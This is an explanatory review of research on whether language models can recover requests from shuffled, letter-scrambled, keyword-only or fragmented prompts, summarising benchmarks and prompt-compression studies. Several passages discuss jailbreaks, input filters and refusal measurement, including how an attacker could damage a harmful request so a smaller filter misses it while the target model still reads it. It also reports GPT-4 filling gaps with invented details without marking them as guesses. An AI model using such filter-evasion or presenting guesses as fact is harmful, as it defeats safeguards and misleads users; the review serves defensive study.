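# Whether language models can recover a malicious request from fragmented, reordered or keyword-only prompts

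## What does it mean to recover a request from a damaged prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply. Recovery means working out the request behind a damaged prompt, which is one whose words someone has removed, reordered, misspelled or mixed with irrelevant text. Models can often do this, which helps people who type in a hurry, leave out words, paste in stray characters or spread one request over several messages. Recovery becomes a safety concern when the request is harmful, because a model that can work out the request may also carry it out.

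### From prompt to reply

Software splits a prompt into tokens, the units that the model reads. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters in English. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". The split depends on spelling, capitals and even the space before a word. One typing error can therefore give the model a very different sequence of tokens, which is a reason to doubt that it could read misspelled text.

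Developers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Instruction tuning then teaches it to carry out what users ask. Safety training often works in the same way. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes how developers show the model queries that break their rules, together with the response they want. That response is usually a refusal to help. A jailbreak prompt is an attempt to get round this training and so circumvent the model's built-in safety mechanisms (*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, 2025).

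Developers also put safeguards around the model. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) sorts these by whether they act on the prompt, during the writing of the reply, or on the finished reply. An input filter, which acts on the prompt, is a separate program or model that checks the text before it reaches the target model, the one that answers the user. Some filters are classifiers trained to spot jailbreak prompts. Others measure perplexity, roughly how improbable a text looks to a language model, and reject text that scores too high, though an innocent prompt full of typing errors also looks improbable. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers combine several, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

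### Kinds of damage

One harmless request can stand for all of them.

| Damage | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | Explain how to remove red wine from a white cotton shirt in 10 minutes, but not with bleach. |
| Telegraphic: function words gone | Explain how remove red wine white cotton shirt 10 minutes, not bleach. |
| Keyword-only | Explain remove wine cotton shirt 10 minutes bleach |
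| Shuffled words | bleach shirt 10 from not wine how but in white minutes remove a red explain cotton to with |
| Scrambled letters | Epaxlin how to rvmoee red wnie form a wtihe ctootn sirht in 10 mtnuies, but not wtih baelch. |
| Inserted noise | Explain how to remove %% red Tuesday wine from a white cotton violin shirt in 10 minutes, kq but not with bleach. |

The telegraphic and keyword-only rows follow the rules in *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), which uses software to label each word with its part of speech. The telegraphic filter deletes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, modal verbs such as "can", and the "to" in infinitives such as "to remove". The keyword-only filter keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers. A third filter keeps only nouns and numbers, and a fourth keeps only the first fifteen tokens of the third's output. Each output is a subset of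 the one before, so a change in accuracy from one level to the next comes from the words removed at that step.

A reader can still follow the telegraphic version. The keyword-only version has lost "not", so it reads most naturally as a request to use bleach. Filters differ in whether they keep negations. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "caveman" mode that also keeps adjectives, question words and negations, and on the shirt request it would leave the same words as the telegraphic filter does. The prompts in two "keyword" experiments may therefore be damaged to very different degrees.

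Shuffling keeps every word but removes the order that shows how the words relate. A reader can't tell from the shuffled row alone whether the wine or the shirt is red, or what "not" applies to, so recovering the request correctly requires knowledge of laundry.

Scrambling reorders the letters within a word. The table shows the mild form, which keeps the first and last letters in place. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) also tests two harsher forms, one that keeps only the first letter in place and one that scrambles every letter, and varies the share of words affected. Full scrambling could turn "but not with bleach" into "tub ton hiwt claheb". "Tub" and "ton" are both English words, and "tub" would fit in a question about washing.

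Noise adds other material around or within the request but leaves the request complete and in order. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes jailbreak prompts as malicious instructions surrounded by distracting text.

A user can also spread a request over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut full instructions into "shards". The first message gives the general aim, and each later one adds a single detail. The shirt request would begin by asking for help with a stained shirt, and later messages would add the wine, the cotton, the ten minutes and the ban on bleach one at a time. As a control, they also put all the shards into a single prompt as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds with the list but fails in the conversation, the failure comes from spreading the request over several messages rather than from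 rewording it.

### Topic, request, harm, refusal

"The model understood" can mean that the model identified the topic, recovered the exact request, judged the request harmful, or refused it.

The keyword-only filter reduces a mildly harmful prompt, "Write a fake doctor's note so I can skip work on Friday", to "Write doctor note skip work Friday". One model replies by explaining when employers may ask for a medical certificate, so it has recovered the topic but not the request. Another correctly restates the request as a forged note for a day off but treats it as a routine writing job, so it has not recognized the harm. A third says that forging a note is dishonest and could get the user fired, which shows that it has recovered the request and recognized the harm, but it writes the note instead of refusing.

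The filter has also deleted the word "fake", so this is one of the damaged prompts that no longer contain the request. A polite message asking a real doctor for a note is a sensible response to the remaining words, and it would be unfair to count a model that drafts one as having failed to understand.

The four questions also don't describe steps that a model must complete in order. A model can refuse without having recovered anything, because a word looked suspicious or because it could not interpret the prompt. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ambiguity of a harmless reply, which may come from a model that recovered the task and refused it, one that never recovered it, or one that answered something else.

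Researchers who study models' internals make similar distinctions. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) separates representing what a sender wanted from acting on it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asks which information a model uses to decide whether to refuse, as distinct from what it comprehends. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) treats the signal that a request is harmful as separate from the signal to write a refusal. Whether models refuse the damaged requests they understand is an empirical question.

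### Why the ability cuts both ways

Jailbreak prompts tend to contain a lot of text besides the request, so a defender can strip a prompt to its core and rely on the target model to recover the request from what remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, do this by replacing the less informative tokens with full stops. Li and colleagues instead keep the whole prompt and add a short extract of the user's apparent intention. Both designs rely on the target model to refuse, so they give little protection if the model fails to recognise the exposed request, or recognises it and answers anyway.

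A malicious user can exploit a model's ability to read damaged text by writing a request that an input filter misses but the target model still understands. A filter has to be fast and cheap to run, and is often a much smaller model than the one it guards. If the filter reads damaged text as well as the target model does, the damage doesn't help the attacker get past it. If neither can read the text, the attacker gets past the filter but receives a useless answer. The attack succeeds when the target model reads the text better than the filter does and then fails to refuse the request.

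### What counts as evidence

Asking the model to restate the request is the most direct test of recovery. Cao and colleagues score restatements by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. Their recovery rate is the share of the damage that the model undoes:

recovery rate = 1 − (edit distance from original to restored text) ÷ (edit distance from original to scrambled text)

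with both distances summed over all the test sentences. Suppose that scrambling puts the shirt request 40 edits from the original, and that the model restores everything except the word "not". Leaving out "not" and its space costs four edits. The model scores 90 per cent for a request it has turned upside down. A fair paraphrase ("What gets wine out of white cotton quickly if I have no bleach?") would do far worse. Edit distance suits scrambled letters, where one correct original exists, and suits keyword-only prompts badly.

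Graders can judge meaning instead. Jiang and colleagues give 2 when the reply shows the core task, its direction and its object, 1 for partial or unstable recovery, including awareness of the topic alone, and 0 for none. This separates topic from request, but the scores depend on the grader. Experimenters can also control what goes missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a detailed image description and deletes a known number of details, so that the experimenters can compare what the assistant recovers with the original description. The assistant may ask the user questions, which is sometimes the only way to recover a lost detail.

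Restating scrambled text is an odd task, and a model may fail it because it did not follow the instruction. So Cao and colleagues also ask ordinary questions about scrambled material, and correct for guessing:

relative performance gain = (accuracy on scrambled text − accuracy on random letters) ÷ (accuracy on intact text − accuracy on random letters)

With accuracies of 75, 30 and 90 per cent for scrambled, random and intact text, the gain is (75 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 75 per cent. In two of the three datasets, though, only the passage or dialogue is scrambled, and the question about it stays intact. A good score on those two shows that the model could read the scrambled evidence, but not that it could work out what a user wanted.

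In either test, a model trained on a sentence may complete it from memory when given a few familiar words, which can look like recovery. Cao and colleagues mainly used questions about news too recent for the models to have memorised. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which tests whether models can put reordered expressions back in order, sorts a sample of the expressions by how common they are on the web.

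A correct answer to the damaged prompt is also evidence of recovery, but a model can be right by luck or by another route. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore score both whether the answer is correct and whether its text agrees with the same model's answer to the uncompressed prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model understands an intent if it gives identical distributions of responses to prompts that share the intent and distinct distributions to prompts that do not. The second condition catches a model that gives the same stain advice whether or not the prompt mentions bleach. The first is probably too strict for damaged prompts, because a terse question may get a shorter answer with the same content.

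It is harder to find out whether the model judges a request harmful. Asking the model directly prompts it to look for harm. Measuring its internal activity avoids this problem, but may pick up information that the model never uses.

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for set phrases, as Li and colleagues did with "sorry" and "cannot" while building their training data. This method is especially error-prone on damaged prompts. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may answer a prompt that has been stripped too far with "I'm sorry, but it's unclear", which a phrase search counts as a refusal even though the model has not understood the prompt. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) notes that phrase matching also ignores whether the reply is coherent or harmful, and adds a second model that classifies each reply as safe or unsafe.

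Jailbreak studies usually report the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Jiang and colleagues also report an understanding rate, the share of replies that identify the task and respond to it rather than merely translating or analysing the wording. If the attack success rate is low and the understanding rate is high, the model usually recognised the request and withheld help. If both are low, the model may not have understood the request. The two rates cannot establish whether a model that replies only "I can't help with that" understood what was asked. Jiang and colleagues normally count such a reply as understanding when the request was in plain English, but in their harder-to-read languages they count a refusal only if it names the task.

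A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the benign answering rate, the share of innocent requests that still get an answer with the defence in place. This rate counts any answer, including bad advice such as using bleach on a shirt it would damage.

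## How well do models read reordered words and scrambled letters?

Researchers were already asking how much models need word order before ChatGPT existed, and the first results suggested that they hardly need it.

### Early models often ignored word order

BERT, a model Google released in 2018, and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT learn by filling in missing words. Developers then fine-tune them to sort texts into categories by training them further on labelled examples. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned all three on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. They kept only the examples that a model got right, shuffled the words of one sentence in each, and tested the model again. In five of the six tasks, between 75 and 90 per cent of the answers stayed correct, where guessing would give 50. One of their shuffled questions reads "marijuana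 can cancer How you smoking give lung?", and a model could still match such a question to its duplicate, apparently because both contained "marijuana" and "cancer". Accuracy fell to chance only on the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

These models may not have recovered the original sentence. When Pham and colleagues swapped just two nouns, which often produces a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, the predictions again hardly changed. A model that had used the new word order should often have changed its answer. The models seem to have compared the words of two texts, or relied on one revealing word, such as "thrilling" in a film review. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) found that models that judge whether one sentence follows from another were similarly insensitive to word order. Some gave the right label to a shuffled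 example after getting the original wrong.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. It scored on average only 3.3 points below a RoBERTa trained on normal text, while a control model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency scored 18 points below. The benefit of the first round of training therefore came mostly from learning which words occur together in a sentence. Even on a test built from word swaps that change the meaning, the model trained on shuffled text scored 90 per cent, against 94 for the one trained on normal text.

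Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled training text still contained information about order. Whole words were shuffled before being split into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together and in order. Short sentences also keep some neighbouring words together by chance. To test whether the model had learned from these traces, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal representations of two words, which came first in the normal sentence. After 2,000 examples, the classifier was right 66 per cent of the time for the model trained on shuffled text, 82 per cent for the normal model, and 50 per cent for a model with no information about position.

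They also argued that the GLUE tasks were too easy. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader needs the word order to know who explained the theory to whom, and therefore who "he" is. On a set of such sentences, the model trained on shuffled text scored 62.9 per cent, against 73.5 for the normal one. On a larger set, whose designers had removed examples with giveaway clues, it scored 55.7, not far above guessing, against 62.9 for the normal model.

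Some tasks need word order, but a model might be able to work the order out from the words. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested this with GPT-2, an early text generator. They gave it passages with the last seven words shuffled and had it score the probability of all 5,040 arrangements. It scored the true order highest 83 per cent of the time. The passages came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, though, so memorisation may have raised this figure.

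A whole sentence has too many possible word orders to score them all, so Whitammer and colleagues used a search. It starts from a random order, cuts the sentence in a few places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the change if GPT-2 assigns the result a higher probability. Human raters compared the reconstructions of unpunctuated sentences with the originals. For sentences under 20 words, more than half of the reconstructions had a similar or identical meaning, but the share dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. Some of the failures still read well. For example, a sentence in which Mao Zedong's essay furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis became one in which Marx and Lenin's essay furthered Mao's, and a reader couldn't tell from the new sentence alone that the names had been swapped.

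The search also shows that a model can depend on word order even when that order can be inferred from the words themselves. On one inference task, BERT's accuracy fell from 84 to 66 per cent when the words were shuffled randomly, and rose to 79 per cent when GPT-2 first rearranged the shuffled words into a likely order.

### Scrambled letters

Scrambling the letters within words keeps the words in order but gives the model unfamiliar tokens. Cao and colleagues measured how well chat models cope with this in Scrambled Bench, their benchmark of restatement and question-answering tests. The table gives the recovery rates of the five strongest models they tested on scrambled news text, with no worked examples in the prompt.

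| Model | First and last letters kept | First letter kept | Every letter scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 86% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82% | 70% | 19% |
| Falcon-180b | 83% | 58% | below 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 71% | 42% | below 0 |

A rate below zero means the model's restoration was further from the original than the scrambled text was. Scrambling every letter put the texts about 135 single-character edits from the originals on average. GPT-4's restorations were 5.5 edits away, which gives a rate of 1 − 5.5 ÷ 135, or 96 per cent. Llama-2-70b's were 181 edits away, which gives 1 − 181 ÷ 135, or minus 34 per cent.

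The models differ little on the mild scramble, which people can also read, but enormously on the harshest one. GPT-4 scored below 95 per cent only when Cao and colleagues scrambled just a fifth of the words. That dip is a quirk of the measure, because scrambling so few words leaves only about 27 edits to undo, and each of the one or two that GPT-4 got wrong therefore lowers its score more.

In the question-answering task on recent news, GPT-4 scored 97.7 per cent with intact evidence and 93.4 per cent with every word of the evidence scrambled. It scored 62.1 per cent when random letters replaced the evidence, because the question, the answer options and the surviving numerals often revealed the answer. After correcting for this baseline, GPT-4 kept 87.8 per cent of its performance on the scrambled text, GPT-3.5-turbo 66 per cent and Llama-2-70b 34 per cent.

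Cao and colleagues scrambled the questions in a set of algebra problems, leaving the numbers and the five answer options intact. Of the tasks in the benchmark, this is the closest to a scrambled user request. After four worked examples in normal spelling, GPT-4 solved 67 per cent of the intact problems and 64 per cent of the fully scrambled ones. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 53 to 30 per cent and text-davinci-003 from 47 to 27, where guessing would give 20. A weak model may therefore understand a scrambled request poorly even if it can pick facts out of a scrambled news story.

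Further tests showed that the first letter of a word helps a model more than the last, as it does for people. Additional training on Wikipedia text with some scrambled words also helped Llama-2-13b, which then restored fully scrambled sentences better than Falcon-180b, a model about fourteen times its size.

GPT-4 scores so high on Scrambled Bench that the benchmark can hardly separate the strong models that came after it. Some later work has looked inside smaller open models instead. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied three Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They shuffled some or all of the inner letters in words of at least ten letters, so that "relationship" became "relatinioshp". At each layer, they compared the model's representations of the scrambled and intact words on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The similarity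 came close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

Wei and colleagues compared only the last token of the scrambled word, and a model may gather the meaning elsewhere or later, so their result doesn't mean that the model half understood the word. These results also don't set a limit for the far stronger models of 2026.

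More surprisingly, blanking out every other word made almost no difference to the similarity. The long words may explain this, since hardly any other word has the same letters as "relationship". Short words can be ambiguous, as with "form" and "from", which become indistinguishable when only their first and last letters are fixed. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) proposed that few English words collide in this way, and that the ones that do appear in such different contexts that a model can easily tell them apart. In Sperduti's tests with BERT, scrambling harmed performance less than expected.

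### Shuffled reasoning chains

The largest recent test of word order uses text that models wrote themselves. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning chain, before they answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected chains from three open models (OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1-671B) on competition mathematics, programming problems, and graduate-level science questions with four options. They then shuffled each chain and gave it back, with the question, to the model that had written it.

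They also supplied the opening of the reply, such as "Thus, the answer is", so that the model had to answer at once. Without that step, a model can ignore the damaged chain and solve the problem from scratch. With no chain, DeepSeek solved 46 per cent of the mathematics problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the forced opening. For "words", Chen and colleagues scattered the words across the whole chain. For "tokens", they scattered the tokens instead, which broke up many words.

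| Task and model | Intact chain | Lines shuffled | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, OLMo | 78.00 | 78.00 | 77.67 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS | 91.33 | 90.94 | 62.21 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek | 88.67 | 89.67 | 89.67 | 16.33 | 0.00 |
| Code, OLMo | 55.91 | 46.31 | 0.25 | 12.81 | 7.64 |
| Code, GPT-OSS | 50.25 | 43.38 | 31.06 | 27.45 | 21.81 |
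| Code, DeepSeek | 63.48 | 61.03 | 27.21 | 20.83 | 0.00 |
| Science, OLMo | 58.08 | 55.56 | 47.98 | 26.77 | 35.86 |
| Science, GPT-OSS | 71.21 | 71.21 | 55.56 | 44.44 | 44.44 |
| Science, DeepSeek | 78.79 | 78.79 | 69.70 | 56.06 | 46.97 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a percentage point. Their figures support this for mathematics but not for code, where OLMo's score fell by almost ten points and GPT-OSS's by seven.

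The effect of word shuffling varies much more between tasks. OLMo lost almost nothing in mathematics, but in code it went from solving more than half of the problems to one in 408. That is worse than its score with no chain, so the shuffled program text seems to have misled it. Much of a program's meaning depends on order, since "a = b" and "b = a" are different instructions. Losses in science were in between, at 9 to 16 points.

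Shuffling tokens nearly destroyed performance in mathematics and pushed two of the three models down to or below their no-chain scores in science. This is compatible with GPT-4's success on scrambled letters. Scrambling letters also changes the tokens, but Cao and colleagues kept each word's letters together between its own spaces, whereas shuffling tokens scatters the pieces of a word over the whole text. When Chen and colleagues replaced every word with a random one from the same chain's vocabulary, accuracy in mathematics fell to between 0 and 3 per cent, so a model that can do without word order still needs the words themselves.

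Chen and colleagues compared OLMo with its base model to find out whether this tolerance comes from instruction tuning. On word-shuffled mathematics the base model scored 78.33 per cent and the tuned model 77.67, and in science they scored 50.51 and 47.98. Chen and colleagues infer that the tolerance arises in the first round of training, on ordinary text. The code results complicate this inference, because instruction tuning evidently changed how OLMo handles disordered code. The base model did better when words were shuffled, scoring 9.85 per cent against 0.25 with words shuffled across the chain, and 34.98 against 3.94 with words shuffled only within their own lines. The tuned model did better when whole lines were shuffled, by 46.31 to 37.93.

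None of this shows that a model can read a shuffled request, because a reasoning chain usually contains the answer, often several times, and the model only has to find it. When Chen and colleagues hid the answer wherever it appeared in GPT-OSS's mathematics chains, accuracy fell from 91 to 73 per cent, and when they hid all the digits it fell to zero. Hiding all the letters raised it to 96 per cent. Inserting a false answer three times as often as the true one made no difference, so the model was not simply picking the most frequent candidate. Leaving out the question lowered accuracy by only two points, so the test does not measure whether a model understands what a user wants.

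### Shuffled facts

An earlier experiment shows how a model can answer correctly from shuffled text that it cannot put back in order. Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, gave models questions that require two linked facts, such as who held an office and when that person was born. They shuffled the words of both facts but left the question unchanged. On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the two Llama 2 models and Google's Flan-T5 performed almost as well as they did with the words in order.

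Because the models might have already known some of the science, Mehrafarin and colleagues also tested them on Bamboogle, a set of questions the models could rarely answer without the facts. The researchers scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Shuffling lowered Llama 2's score from 74 to 63 and Flan-T5's from 96 to 77, so both models still answered most of the questions.

When asked to put the shuffled facts back in order, Llama 2 succeeded in 10 per cent of cases and Flan-T5 in 21 per cent, mostly with short sentences, so the models probably had not answered the questions by restoring the sentences. A shortcut would explain how they answered anyway. If a question begins with "when" and the facts contain one date, the date is probably the answer. To block this shortcut, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the names, dates and numbers that served as answers with gibberish.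 Flan-T5 still scored 97 and Llama 2 scored 49 with the facts in normal order, but they scored 59 and 10 when the facts were shuffled as well.

Both models are small and old, and newer ones might restore the sentences easily. A harder test would use facts in which several names or dates fit the question and only word order shows which is correct.

### Which requests survive reordering

"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three words. Given "bites man dog", a model can detect that the word order is wrong, but the prompt doesn't show who bit whom. The model can only guess the more likely event, that the dog bit the man. This guess will usually be right, except when the user meant the less likely event.

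In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) found this pattern inside BERT and GPT-2. They trained classifiers to predict whether a noun was the subject or the object from a model's internal representation of it. In normal word order, the later layers distinguished "The chef chopped the onion" from "The onion chopped the chef", so the models did use order when it mattered. They then shuffled the words, moving none by more than two places. The classifiers still did well on nouns in their usual roles, but little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles.

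A reordered request therefore loses more of its meaning when its words allow more sensible arrangements. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) reordered several kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in *Word Order's Impacts*. Accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice questions about computer science. It dropped by about 35 per cent on questions such as "Was Richard Nixon born before John F. Kennedy?", and by 26 per cent when the model had to judge whether a piece of code would run for ever.

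Part of the drop on the birth questions may come from the scoring. If the reordering swaps Nixon and Kennedy, the prompt becomes a different question with the opposite answer, and a model that answers the new question correctly loses a mark. A model can't recover the original question from such a prompt, however well it reads damaged text.

The meaning of "Shirt cotton a from wine remove" is recoverable because nobody removes a shirt from wine. Reordering is much more likely to obscure requests that compare two things, convert one unit into another, or describe what one person does to another. "Convert euros to dollars" and "convert dollars to euros" are equally ordinary, so a model that receives the words in random order can only guess or ask. Scrambled letters rarely create this kind of ambiguity, because each word keeps its place in the sentence.

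Shuffling the words of a harmful request hides little from a capable model if they have only one sensible reading, as in "Write a fake doctor's note." But "How can a guard stop a thief?" and "How can a thief stop a guard?" use identical words, so if they are shuffled, a model that settles on the more ordinary reading will give security advice to both users.

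## How much can a model recover from key words alone?

Unlike a shuffled request, a keyword-only request is missing many of the original words. Most of the evidence on how models handle such prompts comes from research on prompt compression, which shortens prompts mainly to save money, because providers charge by the token.

### Why a prompt can lose words and still work

The simplest form of prompt compression deletes some tokens and keeps the rest in their original order. This can work because ordinary language is redundant. After "thank you very", almost every reader expects "much", so deleting "much" loses almost no information.

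Li (2023), in *Unlocking Context Constraints of LLMs*, built a method called Selective Context on this idea. A language model reads the text and estimates how probable each token is, given the tokens before it. The less probable the token, the more information it carries:

self-information in bits = −log₂(probability of the token, given the tokens before it)

A token with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of information, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 carries ten. Deleting isolated tokens would leave very disjointed text, so Selective Context adds up the scores within each phrase or sentence and deletes the lowest-scoring share of these units. *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2023) develops the method further.

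In one of Li's examples, the deleted text includes a clause saying that models with more parameters perform better. When asked what assumption the passage describes, ChatGPT still answered that scaling models up improves them. It may have inferred this from the rest of the passage or learned it in training. A model can learn only what users usually want from training, not what a particular user wanted, so filling gaps is riskier in a request than in a passage of common knowledge.

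Deleting words from a prompt can also introduce errors into the reply, even when the model understands the prompt. In *LongLLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) show a compressor shortening the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen to "Wilhelmgen". The model identified the right person but copied the broken name into its answer. They fix this by looking up the fragment in the original prompt and restoring the full name afterwards.

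In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that a predictable word can still be important. They asked GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts only by deleting words, then labelled each word in the originals as kept or deleted. They trained a small classifier to predict each word's label using the words before and after it. To cut a text in half, the software keeps the half of the words that the classifier scores highest, in their original order. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 86.9 per cent of questions about meetings correctly from transcripts cut to a third of their length, compared with 87.8 per cent from the full transcripts.

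That test left the question itself whole, as did their test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they compressed the worked examples that came before the question. Cutting these examples from 2,366 tokens to 457 left accuracy at 79 per cent. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65 per cent of the characters from prompts with worked examples without changing the content of the output. The share ranged from 38 to 87 per cent and was highest for the largest models. Worked examples seem to be especially redundant because they mainly show a model how to do a task, which a strong model may be able to do without them. Much less can be removed from a short question.

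### GPT-4 rebuilds a meeting transcript

Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to restore compressed transcripts to their original form. They concluded that GPT-4 could do so effectively and that compression had lost no essential information. They support this with two passages, one cut from 200 tokens to 98 and the other from 160 to 83.

Both reconstructions read well and keep the order of business, most of the names and the sums of money, but they change some of the facts. In the first passage, a speaker says that an energy programme has completed over 29,000 projects and operates in 28 counties, after first starting to say "over 20". The compressor kept both county numbers but dropped the words between them, and GPT-4 wrote that 20 out of 28 counties have completed 29,000 projects. GPT-4 also turned the programme's three and a half years in California into the speaker's three and a half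 years with the programme. In the second passage, the council must approve one of three alternatives. The compressor deleted "one of", and in the reconstruction the council can approve all three.

Two passages can't show how often such errors occur. The conditions were also favourable, because the prompt described the text as a meeting transcript with words missing, and the compressor was trained on GPT-4's deletions. Even so, GPT-4 filled the gaps with plausible but invented details and did not mark them as guesses.

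Models can recover a phrase much more exactly when some trace of each missing word remains. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes a typing aid for people with severe motor impairments. The user spells out a few key words and types only the initials of the rest, and a model fine-tuned for the task expands them into a full phrase, using the conversation so far. With five key words spelled out, the model produced exactly the right phrase 93.1 per cent of the time. An initial "n" shows that a word belongs there and that it may be "not", whereas a keyword-only prompt gives no sign that a word is missing.

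### CAVEWOMAN damages the question itself

Adeyemi and colleagues ran the most direct test of keyword-only prompts, using four small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model answered 11,465 questions at five levels of damage. The questions came from GSM8K, from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Easy on school science, CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

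The table shows the filter's rules applied to a reworded GSM8K problem. Janet has nine eggs left to sell at $2 each, so the answer is $18. The last three columns give the reply limit in tokens and, for two of the models, the percentage of all GSM8K problems each answered correctly.

| Level | What the model receives | Reply limit | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Each morning she eats three for breakfast and uses four in muffins for her friends. She sells the rest to neighbours at the farmers' market for $2 an egg. How many dollars does she make a day? | 400 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
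| Telegraphic | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs day. morning she eats three breakfast uses four muffins her friends. She sells rest neighbours farmers' market $2 egg. How many dollars does she make day? | 300 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| Keyword-only | Janet ducks lay 16 eggs day morning eats three breakfast uses four muffins friends sells rest neighbours farmers market 2 egg dollars does make day | 200 | 41.5 | 22.1 |
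| Nouns and numbers | Janet ducks 16 eggs day morning three breakfast four muffins friends rest neighbours farmers market 2 egg dollars day | 150 | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| First 15 of those | Janet ducks 16 eggs day morning three breakfast four muffins friends rest neighbours farmers market | 20 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Removing function words moderately lowered the scores of the two strongest models on this test and lowered those of the small models much more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 77.4 to 46.8 per cent and Gemma from 65.1 to 42.2 per cent. With the keyword-only filter, both models in the table lost more than half of their scores.

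Adeyemi and colleagues tested whether terse prompts save money and found that they mostly did not. The telegraphic filter removed about 15 tokens from the average question, but GPT-5.4's replies grew by 18 tokens, which cost more than the shorter prompt saved. In a second experiment, they left the questions intact and told the models to answer in key words. GPT-4o solved 93.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems this way, so working in key words evidently did not hurt its performance when it had read the whole question.

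### What the low scores measure

Some of the scores are too low for poor comprehension to explain. On BoolQ, answering "yes" or "no" at random would get about half the questions right. GPT-4o scored 35.7 per cent on keyword-only prompts and 5.7 per cent on nouns and numbers alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 15.9 and 1.0 per cent. The models must have stopped giving answers that the scoring software could find.

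One BoolQ question asks whether Harry Potter and the Escape from Gringotts is a roller coaster ride. The noun filter reduces it to "harry potter escape gringotts roller coaster ride", which is no longer a question. A model that responds by describing the ride has interpreted the words correctly, but it gets no credit unless its reply contains a "yes" or "no" that the software can extract.

The same problem affects some scores on intact questions. The system prompt, which accompanied every question, included an instruction to answer accurately and completely but set no format. Adeyemi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their software failed to extract it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, the software could extract an answer from only 3.7 per cent of replies to intact questions, so the model scored 1.0 per cent. The model appeared to improve on questions without function words,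 scoring 6.0 per cent. In the second experiment, the prompt included instructions to reason step by step and put the answer on a final line, and the model scored 88.2 per cent on the same intact questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4 per cent on intact GSM8K problems with the first prompt and 95.1 per cent with the second.

Adeyemi and colleagues checked how often the software extracted the answers. In 45 of their 80 baselines, one for each combination of model, dataset and experiment, it extracted fewer than 95 per cent. The GSM8K baselines of the two GPT models are among the more reliable, because the models scored about 90 per cent and the software must have extracted at least that share of the answers. It may still have missed more answers at the deeper levels.

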